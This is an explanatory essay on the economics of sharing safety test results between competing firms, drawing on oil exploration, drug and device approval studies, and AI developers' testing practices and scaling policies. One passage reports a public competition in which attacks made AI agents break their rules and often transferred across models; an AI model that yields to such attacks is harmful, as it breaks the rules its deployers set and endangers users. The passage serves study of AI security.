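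Economists have found a similar pattern in ordinary research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. Each dollar that A's research takes off its own unit cost also takes s dollars off B's. When a firm decides alone, its marginal return on research is proportional to 2 − s, because lowering its rival's costs reduces its own profit. When the firms decide together, the return is proportional to 1 + s. Firms therefore do more research when they decide separately than when they decide together if s is below 0.5, and less if it is above.

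The threshold in the testing example is 0.5 only by coincidence, since it depends on c and m. The losses in the two models also differ. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms choose how much research to do but not when, so a high spillover leads to too little research rather than late research. In their model, firms also do less research than would be best for society, whether they compete or cooperate, because they ignore part of what customers gain.

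### How private bad news slows a race

A firm can also learn from a rival's silence. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that test the same risky idea and race to invest in it first. Testing is free in the model, so no firm waits to save money, and sharing results matters only because it affects the race.

Suppose firms A and B are developing the same kind of product, which has a 50 percent chance of being good. Launching it costs $6 million. The first firm to launch earns $10 million if the product is good, and otherwise a launch earns nothing. If the product is bad, each firm's tests reveal this after 15 months on average. If it is good, the tests never find a fault, so a firm becomes more confident the longer it tests without finding one. Launching first breaks even when the chance that the product is good reaches 60 percent.

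If both firms publish every failure immediately, they always have the same information. After three months without a failure at either firm, the chance that the product is good is 60 percent. If they waited any longer, a launch would be profitable and each would try to launch just before the other. They therefore launch at three months and expect to earn nothing.

If failures stay private, A can't tell whether B is still testing or has found a fault and dropped out. After about six months of clean tests, A estimates a 60 percent chance that the product is good. Suppose both firms plan to launch on that day, and a coin toss decides the winner if both try. If the product is good, B will certainly try, so A wins half the time. If the product is bad, B may already have dropped out, so A is more likely to win. Once A knows it has won, it should therefore lower its estimate to 53 percent, and at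 that estimate the launch loses money.

This is a winner's curse, in which winning is bad news about the prize. Because of it, the firms can't both plan to launch on the same fixed date. If that date were late enough for the winner to break even, each firm would gain by launching slightly earlier, when it would be sure of winning and would learn nothing bad from having won. In equilibrium, each firm instead chooses a random date after the six-month point. If the product is good, the first launch comes after about ten months on average.

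Publishing failures therefore brings the launch forward from about ten months to three, but it makes the firms no better off. They learn more each month but spend fewer months learning. With or without publication, a launched product has a 60 percent chance of being good, two thirds of bad products reach the market, and the firms expect to earn nothing. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that this holds for any number of identical firms and any probability that a failure becomes public.

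The race to launch destroys the value of sharing test results. At a discount rate of 0.1, a firm without rivals would test for about 3.3 years and expect to earn $1.3 million. Two firms that shared their results and agreed on a launch date would launch after two years and expect to earn $1.5 million between them, and only 4 percent of bad products would pass their tests.

If a bad launch does more harm to society than to the firm, secrecy may even be better for society, because it delays launches. Suppose a good launch is worth $10 million to society and a bad one costs it $20 million. Each launch then has an expected value of −$2 million. In this example, the delay reduces society's expected loss by only about 6 percent, and just as many bad products are launched in the end, so this is a weak argument for secrecy.

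Earlier versions of the paper gave this argument more prominence. The abstract of *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) says the result gives a reason not to make scientists disclose negative results, especially when competition is severe. The 2022 abstract says only that a planner who wants to avoid unprofitable investments "may then prefer private signals". The 2025 abstract leads with the finding that disclosure makes no difference among identical firms, and the case for secrecy appears in the text as a possible rationale. All three versions recommend softening winner-take-all competition before promoting openness.

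### When one disclosure rule for everyone backfires

The 2025 paper also considers firms that disclose different amounts. Suppose B publishes every failure and A publishes none, and ignore discounting. A learns from both firms' tests, while B learns only from its own. B won't launch in the first six months because its results aren't yet good enough, so A can keep testing during that time without the risk that B launches first. If neither firm has had a failure by the end of the six months, A puts the chance that the product is good at 69 percent. A expects to earn about $0.67 million and B expects nothing.

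If a regulator then made A publish too, B would gain nothing and A would lose its $0.67 million. The firms would return to the race at three months. A milder rule could also hurt the firms. Suppose A publishes none of its failures and B publishes half, and a rule raises both shares by 50 percentage points. Their combined profit falls from about $0.33 million to $0.27 million, because B becomes willing to launch sooner and A has less time to learn.

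The effect changes when a firm loses less profit by coming second. If the second firm would earn $2 million from a good product, the same rule raises combined profit slightly, from $2.33 million to $2.37 million.

Bobtcheff and colleagues then let the firms choose whether to publish and allow a government to pay for each published failure. Neither firm publishes if the payment is tiny, and both do if it is large. In the winner-take-all example, the best payment is about $0.67 million. Each firm is then equally likely to publish everything or nothing, which maximizes the chance that exactly one publishes.

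This result shouldn't be applied directly to AI safety. The paper measures welfare by the firms' profits and leaves out people injured by a bad product. It also treats tests as free, so in its model a publishing rule can't discourage testing. And several AI developers can sell competing models at once, which puts them closer to the case where disclosure helps. More generally, a rule requiring firms to publish faults may also lead them to release sooner unless something else holds them back.

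### Whether firms will report bad results

A firm may gain by letting its rival repeat a mistake. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that choose between a risky line of research and a safer one, and may discover that the risky line is a dead end. A firm that discovers this keeps quiet, because it benefits while its rival wastes money repeating the failed work. Firms also abandon the risky line too early.

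Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that public information is always best in Akcigit and Liu's model. They attribute the difference from their own results to the kind of news that firms receive. In their own model, firms learn from bad news and suffer the winner's curse, while the public signals in Akcigit and Liu's model are breakthroughs. Akcigit and Liu also examine a central scheme that rewards firms for promptly sharing what they know.

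Publication records suggest that even researchers often leave bad results unpublished. The 2021 version of *Negative results in science* cites a study by Turner and colleagues of antidepressant trials that American drug regulators used in approval decisions. Of the published trials, 94 percent had positive results, but the share fell to 51 percent when unpublished trials were included. A rival who read only the published trials would have had far too favourable a view of the drugs.

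A firm has more reasons to keep quiet about a safety fault than about a failed research idea. Suppose A finds a fault that B's model probably shares. Publishing would cost A $3 million in lost customers and legal claims and would save B $1 million in testing. A has no reason to publish unless B's failure would also hurt A. If B's fault has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost A $20 million through new regulation and lost public trust, warning B is worth up to $4 million to A. Firms are therefore more likely to disclose faults that could discredit the whole industry than ordinary ones.

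A may also avoid running the test. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies a firm that can use some of its resources to investigate whether its product is harmful, but doing so lowers its chance of finishing the product. Anything it finds becomes public. A regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can then investigate, ban the product, or allow it and charge a fine if the size of the harm is known.

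Suppose a product would earn the firm $10 million, and the fine is $4 million if the harm is known. If the regulator leaves the product on sale while the harm is unknown, an investigation can only cost the firm money. If the regulator would instead ban the product 80 percent of the time when the harm is unknown, the firm expects $2 million without evidence and $6 million with it, so it has a reason to investigate. A fine of the full $10 million would remove that reason.

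Figueroa and colleagues prove that a firm does not investigate whenever fines, bans and the regulator's budget are set so that the regulator makes the best decisions for society. When expected harm is low, the product stays on sale without evidence. When expected harm is high, the regulator has enough reason to investigate only if it can collect the firm's entire profit as a fine. To make the firm investigate, the rules must keep fines below the firm's full profit, allow bans without proof and, in some cases, limit the regulator's budget. Even these rules fail if consumers expect the product to benefit them more than it harms them.

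Rules that distort the regulator's decisions in this way may have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. In one numerical example, a product is worth 2 to society, half of it to consumers, and its expected harm is 1.35. A planner who controlled everything would have the firm spend 37 percent of its resources on investigating harm. Under the best rules available in practice, the firm spends nothing on it. If the expected harm is 1.65, the benefits of the distortion outweigh its drawbacks, and the firm spends 38 percent. In that case, the regulator's budget is larger than the efficient one.

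Competition makes each firm investigate less, because resources used to investigate can't help it win the market. But more firms can discover the harm, and a discovery by either one informs everybody. In another of the paper's examples, a firm without rivals has a 47.5 percent chance of discovering the harm. With two competing firms, the chance depends on how much luck affects who wins. When luck matters little, neither investigates. When it matters somewhat more, each has an 18 percent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 33 percent. When luck matters most, those chances rise to 31 and 52 percent.

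That increase depends on findings being public. Figueroa and colleagues leave the question of firms concealing findings to later work. They suggest that concealment would make regulators more cautious, which could either discourage firms from investigating or push them to investigate to avoid a ban.

### Methods, findings and fixes

The kind of information a firm shares matters as much as the amount. A firm can share a method, such as a set of test questions or the software that runs them; a finding, such as a particular fault in its model; or a fix, such as a training technique that removes the fault.

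Firms can share testing methods before any of them has run a test. Suppose A and B build their testing software together, which cuts each firm's cost of a full test from $2 million to $1.6 million. Neither has to wait for the other's result to get the saving, so sharing methods lowers costs without rewarding the firm that tests second. But it also makes the two firms' tests less independent. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which makes a good score less informative.

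Sharing findings gives B a reason to wait, because B can use A's findings only after A has tested. A's results also affect whether B should test. Suppose B's model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, a test would catch 70 percent of unsafe models, and releasing an unsafe model would cost B $15 million. The test costs $2 million and saves B $2.1 million on average, so B should run it. With a risk correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, bad news about A's model raises B's risk to 60 percent and the test's value to $6.3 million. Good news lowers the risk to 10 percent and the test's value to about $1 million, so B skips the test despite the remaining risk.

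A firm can lead its rivals to test more by publishing faults, or to test less by publishing clean results. A firm that wants to advertise its safety has more reason to publish clean results, but these are less useful to the public if rivals rely on them instead of running their own tests.

Sharing a fix can save B more than sharing a finding, since B doesn't have to work out a solution. It may also remove more of A's lead. But the public benefits directly if B uses the fix, and A can share it without fully describing the fault. If A publishes a fault before B has a fix, attackers may use the information against B's customers. Telling B first avoids much of that danger, but leaves other developers and customers uninformed for a time.

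### How far a result on one AI model applies to another

Evidence from ordinary question-answering suggests that language models share many weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

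This result suggests that B shouldn't assume its model is free of A's faults just because a different company built it. It doesn't give a value for ρ, the risk correlation, because the 60 percent figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, and agreeing on a wrong answer to a test question is different from sharing a dangerous fault.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides closer evidence from a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (roughly 3 percent) succeeded. When the organisers tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, they found that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

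These results make a bad finding much more informative than a clean one. If an attack works on A's model, B has good reason to try it, and trying a known attack costs far less than discovering a new one. If an attack fails on A's model, B's model may still be vulnerable, because A may have trained its model to resist that particular attack. B's model will also have faults that A's doesn't. Suppose each model has ten serious faults, six of which they share. With a perfect report on A's model, B could find those six in its own model but would still have to look for the other four itself.

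The two studies also cover models from 2025, and neither measures whether dangerous capabilities appear together in different developers' models. A spillover near 1 is most plausible when firms build their products on the same AI developer's model, because all of those products inherit the model's faults.

### Safety spending by providers and their customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such a supply chain, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. The example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses decide how much safety training to add for their own use. Finally, the businesses compete for customers. They bear the cost of accidents, and the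 provider benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

The spending in this model is on safety training rather than tests, and nobody chooses when to act. But the provider's spending spills over to benefit every business, while each business's own spending helps only that business.

Each business aims for a certain total level of safety and adds enough to the provider's contribution to reach it. If the provider does more, the businesses free-ride by doing less, but the total never falls.

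Competition leads the businesses to spend more than would maximise their combined profit. A business that reduces its accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. Suppose five businesses sell very similar products (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, each business then aims for a level of safety about 90 percent above the level that maximises their combined profit, and about 9 percent above the best level when customers' gains from lower prices are also counted. If the products are less similar (0.5), each business aims about 50 percent above the level that maximises combined profit and about 3 percent below the level that also counts customers' gains.

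This is not necessarily too much safety for society, because neither benchmark includes the direct harm to customers from accidents. But the finding shows that competition need not reduce spending on safety. Here a safer product wins customers straight away, whereas in the races described earlier, a firm had to give up sales to make its product safer.

The provider can spend too little on safety data, because part of the benefit goes to the businesses. Suppose it has ten customers and all safety data costs the same to collect. Suppose also that the provider's data is less relevant to any one business, so its value to each grows only with the square root of the amount. Each business wants 8 units of safety. Total spending is lowest if the provider collects 25 units of data, which are worth 5 to each business, and each business adds 3. If the provider charges a flat fee and has half the bargaining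 power, it collects only about 6 units, worth 2.5 to each business, and each business adds 5.5. The businesses are as safe as they would be under the cheapest arrangement, but the industry spends about 11 percent more.

All ten businesses would gain by paying the provider to do more, but they don't do so when each negotiates separately. With enough customers, the provider may do all the safety work itself because its spending benefits so many businesses. If it still does too little, the businesses don't make up the difference, so both safety and spending are too low.

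A minimum safety standard for either the provider or the businesses never lowers the total in this model. While the businesses still add to the provider's safety work, a moderate standard for the provider also raises the industry's profit, because it moves safety work to where it is cheapest. A very strict standard could lead businesses to stop using the provider's model or drive the provider out of the market.

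The square-root rule in the example is one case of an assumption about how well safety training transfers from the provider to its customers. Tsoy bases it on a theoretical result about machine learning rather than measurements of AI models in use. He limits the analysis to frequent, lower-impact errors that more data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will hear from its customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, and can pay for better training. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, because that danger would hardly affect its sales.

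## What do other industries show about waiting for others' results?

Firms rarely announce that they are waiting for a rival to test, so economists infer it from when firms act. Oil exploration has some of the best records. An exploration well is an expensive test of whether the seabed holds oil, and its result is also evidence about nearby plots. Each firm has the sole right to drill its own plot, so it can usually wait without losing its oil. Because rivals can use the results and drilling first brings almost no advantage, the models predict a lot of waiting.

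### Drilling next to a neighbour in the Gulf of Mexico

*The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies 2,255 leases that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979 for tracts off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana. Before a sale, firms could survey the seabed with seismic equipment but not drill. The winner of a tract then had five years to start drilling or lose the lease. A well took about three months and cost roughly $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the explored tracts produced any revenue.

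This case tests what firms do when they can see each other's results. Neighbours could watch a rig at work, and a firm that found oil could not hide the find for long, because it had to drill more wells to extract the oil.

Hendricks and Porter model drilling by two neighbours as a war of attrition and use their data to estimate what a firm gains and loses by waiting. The average explored tract earned $3.65 million after drilling costs. At a discount rate of 1 percent a quarter, waiting three months therefore cost a firm about $37,000. If its neighbour drilled first, the firm could avoid a dry well about half the time, which was worth about $750,000. The cost of waiting equals the expected saving if the neighbour has a 5 percent chance of drilling each quarter. At that rate, there is a 15 percent chance that neither firm drills before the last quarter of the lease. A single owner of both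 tracts would drill one at once and decide about the other three months later.

The records broadly fit this model. The table shows the percentage of undrilled tracts where firms began drilling in each year of the lease, for small and large groups of neighbouring tracts sold in the same year.

| Year of lease | Groups of up to 10 tracts | Groups of more than 20 tracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 32% |
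| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |

Firms drilled many tracts early, slowed down, and then sped up again before their leases ran out. The quarterly drilling rate peaked in the twentieth and last quarter of the lease. In the theory, such a deadline can end the waiting if firms can act at any instant, but a firm that needs three months to drill a well can't do that.

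Firms never drilled 24 percent of the tracts, although they had paid an average of almost $3 million for each of those. The model predicts 25 percent, because half the time the first of two neighbours to drill finds nothing and the second then gives up, leaving one of their two tracts undrilled.

If the firms had coordinated, they would have finished drilling sooner in groups with only a few tracts. Hendricks and Porter accept that firms may have coordinated in the smallest groups. Drilling had stopped before the fifth year in about 65 percent of the groups of up to ten tracts, which averaged three or four tracts. But in 23 of the 30 largest groups, firms were still starting on new tracts in the fifth year.

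Surprisingly, firms did not coordinate more, even though they could legally bid together. Hendricks and Porter suggest that a firm would have had to show its partners how it interpreted seismic surveys, which would have helped them bid against it later.

Some drillers also had a reason to hurry, because firms above the same pool draw on the same oil. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, notes that neighbours can therefore harm each other through extraction as well as help each other with information. Firms can agree to divide the revenue from a shared pool, but such agreements covered only 383 of the 2,255 tracts. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, Hendricks and Kovenock (1989) find that firms tend to drill too much where they expect a large pool and too little where they don't. Choi and colleagues found a similar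 pattern for product releases, where firms rush too much when the risk is moderate and wait too much when it is higher.

### How researchers tell waiting from ordinary delay

A firm may drill late for reasons unrelated to its neighbours' results. It may have no rig, be short of cash, hope for a higher oil price or leave its worst tracts until last.

Leaving the worst tracts until last can explain why the drilling rate falls over the first few years, but not why it rises at the end. Firms probably weren't waiting for a better price on most of the Gulf leases either, because real oil and gas prices barely moved in most of those years. But a rush before a deadline is weak evidence by itself that firms wait for each other's results, since a firm with too few rigs would also put off some tracts for as long as it could.

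Hendricks and Porter looked at what predicted drilling in each year. In the first year, firms were more likely to drill the tracts they had bid most for. By the fifth year, a firm's own bid no longer predicted whether it would drill, and drilling depended more on what neighbours had found. In the first year, firms were also less likely to drill when bids on neighbouring tracts were high, even though high bids suggest that the area is promising. Perhaps they expected their neighbours to drill soon and wanted to see the results first.

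Other results were weaker. Firms would be expected to wait less when one of them owns most of the tracts in an area, because that firm gains the most from an early well. The first-year estimate was consistent with this but not statistically significant. Firms also responded more to the number of wells nearby than to the number of successful ones, which is odd if they were waiting for results. Hendricks and Porter suggest that firms may have learned about successes only after a delay.

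*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) has a better way to rule out ordinary delay. The study covers 1964 to 1990 in the northern North Sea, where the British government licensed blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres. It compares blocks that the same firm held in the same month, so a cash shortage or a change in the oil price should affect them all. It also allows for lasting differences between blocks, such as geology.

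A firm was more likely to explore a block when it held more of the surrounding blocks. Its chance of drilling in a given month was 1.7 percentage points higher if it held all of them than if it held none. This is consistent with firms waiting for rivals' results, because a firm that holds all the surrounding blocks has no neighbour to wait for and can use everything it learns. Firms also explored less after the government gave rivals new licences nearby.

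Another possible explanation is that firms collect licences in the areas where they expect to find oil, and then explore those areas more. Hodgson acknowledges that ruling this out would take records of the licences each firm applied for, which aren't available.

### When results stay private for five years

British rules kept the results of an exploration well private for about five years before the government published them. The North Sea therefore shows how firms behave when they can only partly see rivals' results. It also shows the effect of a weak legal duty to test. Licences typically required at most one exploration well per block, while firms drilled an average of ten before they developed a block for production. On almost a quarter of the blocks they explored, firms drilled the first well after the licence deadline.

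A rival's result was useful because success on one block made success on neighbouring blocks more likely. Hodgson estimates a correlation of 0.47 between the chances of success at places 18 kilometres apart, falling to almost nothing three blocks away.

Results could leak before publication, for example through contractors who worked for several firms. Hodgson estimates that a firm saw 64 percent of its rivals' results while they were still private, based on how firms reacted to their own wells and to rivals' wells. Suppose a firm is 10 percentage points more likely to drill after a successful well of its own than after a dry one. If the gap is only 6.4 points for a rival's wells, the firm is behaving as if it had seen 64 percent of them. This assumes that firms see a result either completely or not at all. The figure differs from the spillover s because it measures the chance of seeing a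 result rather than the share of cost saved.

Hodgson then built a model of the firms' choices and simulated what they would have done under other conditions. Surplus here means oil revenue minus costs. It includes the government's share and is valued as of 1964, in billions of 2015 dollars.

| Simulation | Blocks developed | Surplus ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 34 | 5.35 |
| Firms never wait for rivals' results | 56 | 9.27 |
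| Firms see every result but don't change their plans | 39 | 6.96 |
| Firms see every result and adjust their plans | 37 | 4.72 |
| Firms share results and maximise joint profit | 89 | 13.02 |

In Hodgson's simulation, exploration happens about a year and a half sooner when firms never wait for each other. Surplus rises by 73 percent, or by 52 percent (the figure in the paper's summary) if later years count as much as earlier ones. These figures measure the surplus lost to free-riding and don't forecast the effect of any policy. Hodgson removed the waiting by having each firm believe that no rival would ever drill again, which the firms would soon have found to be false.

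Sharing every drilling result helps if firms keep drilling as before, because they waste fewer wells on poor areas. But if firms adjust their drilling, they wait more for each other's results, and surplus ends up 12 percent lower than under the actual rules.

Sharing looks better in Hodgson's simulations of different privacy periods, which tested 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years. Publishing results immediately gave the highest surplus, 28 percent above the five-year rule. It made firms less willing to explore, which by itself would have reduced the number of wells by about 2.5 percent, but firms developed 11.6 percent more blocks for each well they drilled. A period of 7.5 years was also better than five because firms had less reason to wait, but a longer period slowed learning too much.

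The 28 percent gain is hard to reconcile with the 12 percent loss, since in both cases firms see every result at once and adjust their plans. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2019 version, ending free-riding raised surplus by 31 percent and full information added a further 38 percent. In the 2024 version, the two effects are 52 and 24 percent, so free-riding has replaced secrecy as the larger problem. Both versions find that free-riding substantially reduces surplus, but the study doesn't establish whether the government should have published results sooner.

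Hodgson also simulated firms that expected oil prices to stay the same and so had no reason to wait for a better price. The paper concludes that waiting for better prices cost much less than free-riding, but it gives identical figures for this simulation and for one that rearranges the licences, so the price simulation's figures may be a mistake.

In the simulation with rearranged licences, each firm's blocks are closer together, so the firm learns more about its own blocks from its wells, and its rivals learn less about theirs. The number of blocks developed rises by 14 percent and surplus by 4 percent, although the average block gains only a third of an additional neighbour with the same owner. A regulator can therefore reduce free-riding a little without changing which firms can see which results.

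### What going first costs a device maker

In medicine, a firm must satisfy a regulator before it can sell, so it can't respond to a rival's lead by skipping its tests. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examined how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve medical devices. This case can show how a legal duty to test affects the first-mover advantage.

The first device of its type spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in approval than the devices that followed it, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Harder engineering doesn't seem to explain the extra time, because approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was.

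If firm A applies for approval a year before firm B and A's device is the first of its type, A will be alone on the market for less than five months instead of twelve. If B applies only a few months after A, B might get approval first. A firm that is nearly ready therefore has a reason to let a rival apply first, even if it never sees the rival's test results.

Earlier studies had found that the regulator favours early movers in drugs, the opposite of the finding for medical devices. In an online discussion of her research, Stern (2013) said that approval shortens the first device maker's time alone on the market but lengthens the first drug maker's. The same agency can therefore require tests from every firm and still reward or penalise going first.

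The penalty should matter most to small firms, which can less easily afford seven more months without sales. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides some support for this. It examines occasions when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others. The quantity and quality of new technology rose in the types with looser rules, especially among small and inexperienced firms. But looser rules help followers as well as pioneers, so this is only indirect evidence about who goes first.

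The extra 7.2 months also don't show that any firm waited. The count starts only when a firm applies, so it measures how much time a firm could save by going second, not how many firms chose to.

### When a rival's drug fails

Firms learn something about their own drugs from a competitor's drug trial, especially if it fails. *Trials and Terminations* by Krieger (2021) examines whether firms then abandon similar projects, and so tests how much the similarity of risks matters.

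When a rival's drug fails, the failure suggests that a firm's own drug may not work either if both work in the same way. But if both would treat the same patients, the failure also removes a competitor, which is a reason to continue. A firm that learns nothing from its rivals' results should therefore become less likely to drop a project after a competitor fails.

Krieger uses a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of news of a failure from projects that firms would have dropped anyway. Suppose firms drop 5 percent of their projects in a typical period, but after a failure they drop 12 percent of the projects that resemble the failed one and 6 percent of unrelated projects. The drop rate rose by 7 percentage points for similar projects and by 1 point for unrelated ones, so the estimated effect of the news is 6 points. This estimate is valid only if both rates would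 have changed by the same amount without the news.

MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors' R&D failures?* reports the main finding of an earlier version, which covered failures in phase II, the middle stage of testing in patients. After a rival's drug failed, firms were more likely to drop a project that used similar technology than one aimed at a similar market. They seem to have treated the failure mainly as information about the science.

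The risk correlation (ρ) shows why similarity matters so much. Suppose B's drug has a 30 percent chance of working, would be worth $100 million if it works, and costs $20 million to test. B expects to gain $10 million by running the trial now. A will soon finish a trial of an equally promising drug.

If ρ is 0.5, A's failure would cut B's chance of success to 15 percent, and B would cancel its trial. A's success would raise that chance to 65 percent. Waiting for A is then worth $13.5 million, minus the cost of the delay. If ρ is only 0.2, B would still have a 24 percent chance after A's failure and would run its trial anyway, so it would gain nothing by waiting. In this example, B has a reason to wait only if ρ is above one third.

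Krieger measures how firms react to bad news once they have it, but a strong reaction doesn't show that a firm delayed a trial to wait for the news. A rival's failure can save a drug maker the whole cost of a trial. A rival's success saves it much less, because it still has to run its own trial unless the law lets it rely on the rival's data.

The most original drugs may give rivals the most information. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) link drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecules and find that novel candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire later drugs that succeed. A firm that tests a new idea therefore helps other firms more than one that makes a small change to a known drug, but it also has more trouble telling in advance whether its idea is good.

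### How far the comparison goes

The oil studies offer the clearest evidence of waiting, but oil firms risked less by being late than most firms do. A lease protects a driller from competitors for years, whereas a software firm can lose customers within weeks. The studies of the Gulf and the North Sea show that firms wait when they have almost no reason to hurry, but not how strong a first-mover advantage would have to be to stop them from waiting.

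Oil also stays where it is, so a well from 1970 was still informative when the government published its result in 1975, and a firm could gain by waiting five years for it. A five-year-old safety test would be of little use if the product had changed several times since, so the best privacy period for wells is no guide to the best one for such tests.

In all of these industries, firms could not sell the product while they waited. An undrilled tract produces nothing to sell, and the law kept unapproved drugs and devices off the market. The studies therefore offer no evidence about the most dangerous case for the public, in which a firm sells an untested product while it waits for a rival's results.

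The largest difference is who bears the loss. A dry well costs its driller about $1.5 million and harms nobody else. Oil spills harm others, but the estimates of surplus leave them out. Hodgson finds that the industry would gain from exploring sooner, and that gain is close to society's gain as long as spills are rare. When a product may be unsafe, however, a gain for the industry may not be a gain for society. In the model by Choi and colleagues, waiting was better for society, even when it cost the firms money, if an unsafe product could do enough harm.

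## Do AI developers test early, hurry or wait?

AI developers have more reason to hurry than the oil firms did, but it is harder to tell what they do. There is no public register of AI tests like the drilling records economists used to study oil firms, so the evidence comes from testers' accounts, company policies and announcements of delays.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but only days with o3. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless'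 AI push*.

This looks like a preemption game, but the two figures probably exaggerate the change, because tests that take months to build can take days to rerun. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation doesn't explain everything the Financial Times reported. OpenAI had promised to check whether extra training could make its models useful for purposes such as making biological weapons. According to the newspaper, it had done this only with older, less capable models.

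The complaints continued in 2026. In July, some outside testers told Axios that they now had days, instead of weeks, to test a new model. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit.

A developer can spend less time testing each release without testing less overall. Suppose it used to spend 12 weeks testing one release a year and now spends two weeks on each of eight releases. It tests for 16 weeks a year instead of 12, but each model gets a sixth of the time. Two weeks may be too short if each model can do things the last one couldn't, though when the models are very similar, the developer can still learn a lot about the latest one from earlier tests.

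The testers describe pressure to release, which fits a race better than free-riding, since a racing firm would release as soon as it could. Free-riding could also shorten tests, because a firm that relies on a rival's results needs to do less testing itself, but that firm would wait for those results before finishing its own tests.

OpenAI says that new requirements have since slowed its releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release to the public. This is the company's own account, and the dates on which outside testers gained access to each model would be better evidence.

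### Clauses about competitors

Developers publish policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model, and some of these policies take competition into account. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it could lower the safeguards it requires if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

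Under this rule, one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone. If two developers' safeguards each score 80 out of 100, neither developer has grounds to weaken them first. But if a third developer releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40, the other two could both lower theirs to just above 40, provided they judged that this added little to the overall risk.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in.

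Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026), the February 2026 version dropped the requirement to pause training if the company could not keep its models under control.

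Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore keeps its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

According to an appendix, if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

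A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The promise to delay applies when a delay would do the least harm to Anthropic's competitive position, because a firm with a long lead can test for an extra month and still be first. In the models of racing, the danger is greatest when rivals are close together. For cases that the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

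Anthropic may also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

This argument resembles the race in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a firm keeps going because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. Anthropic's argument, however, is about society rather than its own profits. It claims that the world is safer if careful developers stay at the frontier. That may be true, but Anthropic is badly placed to judge because it earns money by staying there.

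The change was also less abrupt than it appears. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions stated that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Anthropic (2026) lists an April revision clarifying that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

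The clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to affect their safety decisions, but not that any developer has yet skipped a test because of a rival. Anthropic writes that it fears one developer pausing while others go on without strong safeguards, but that this has not happened yet.

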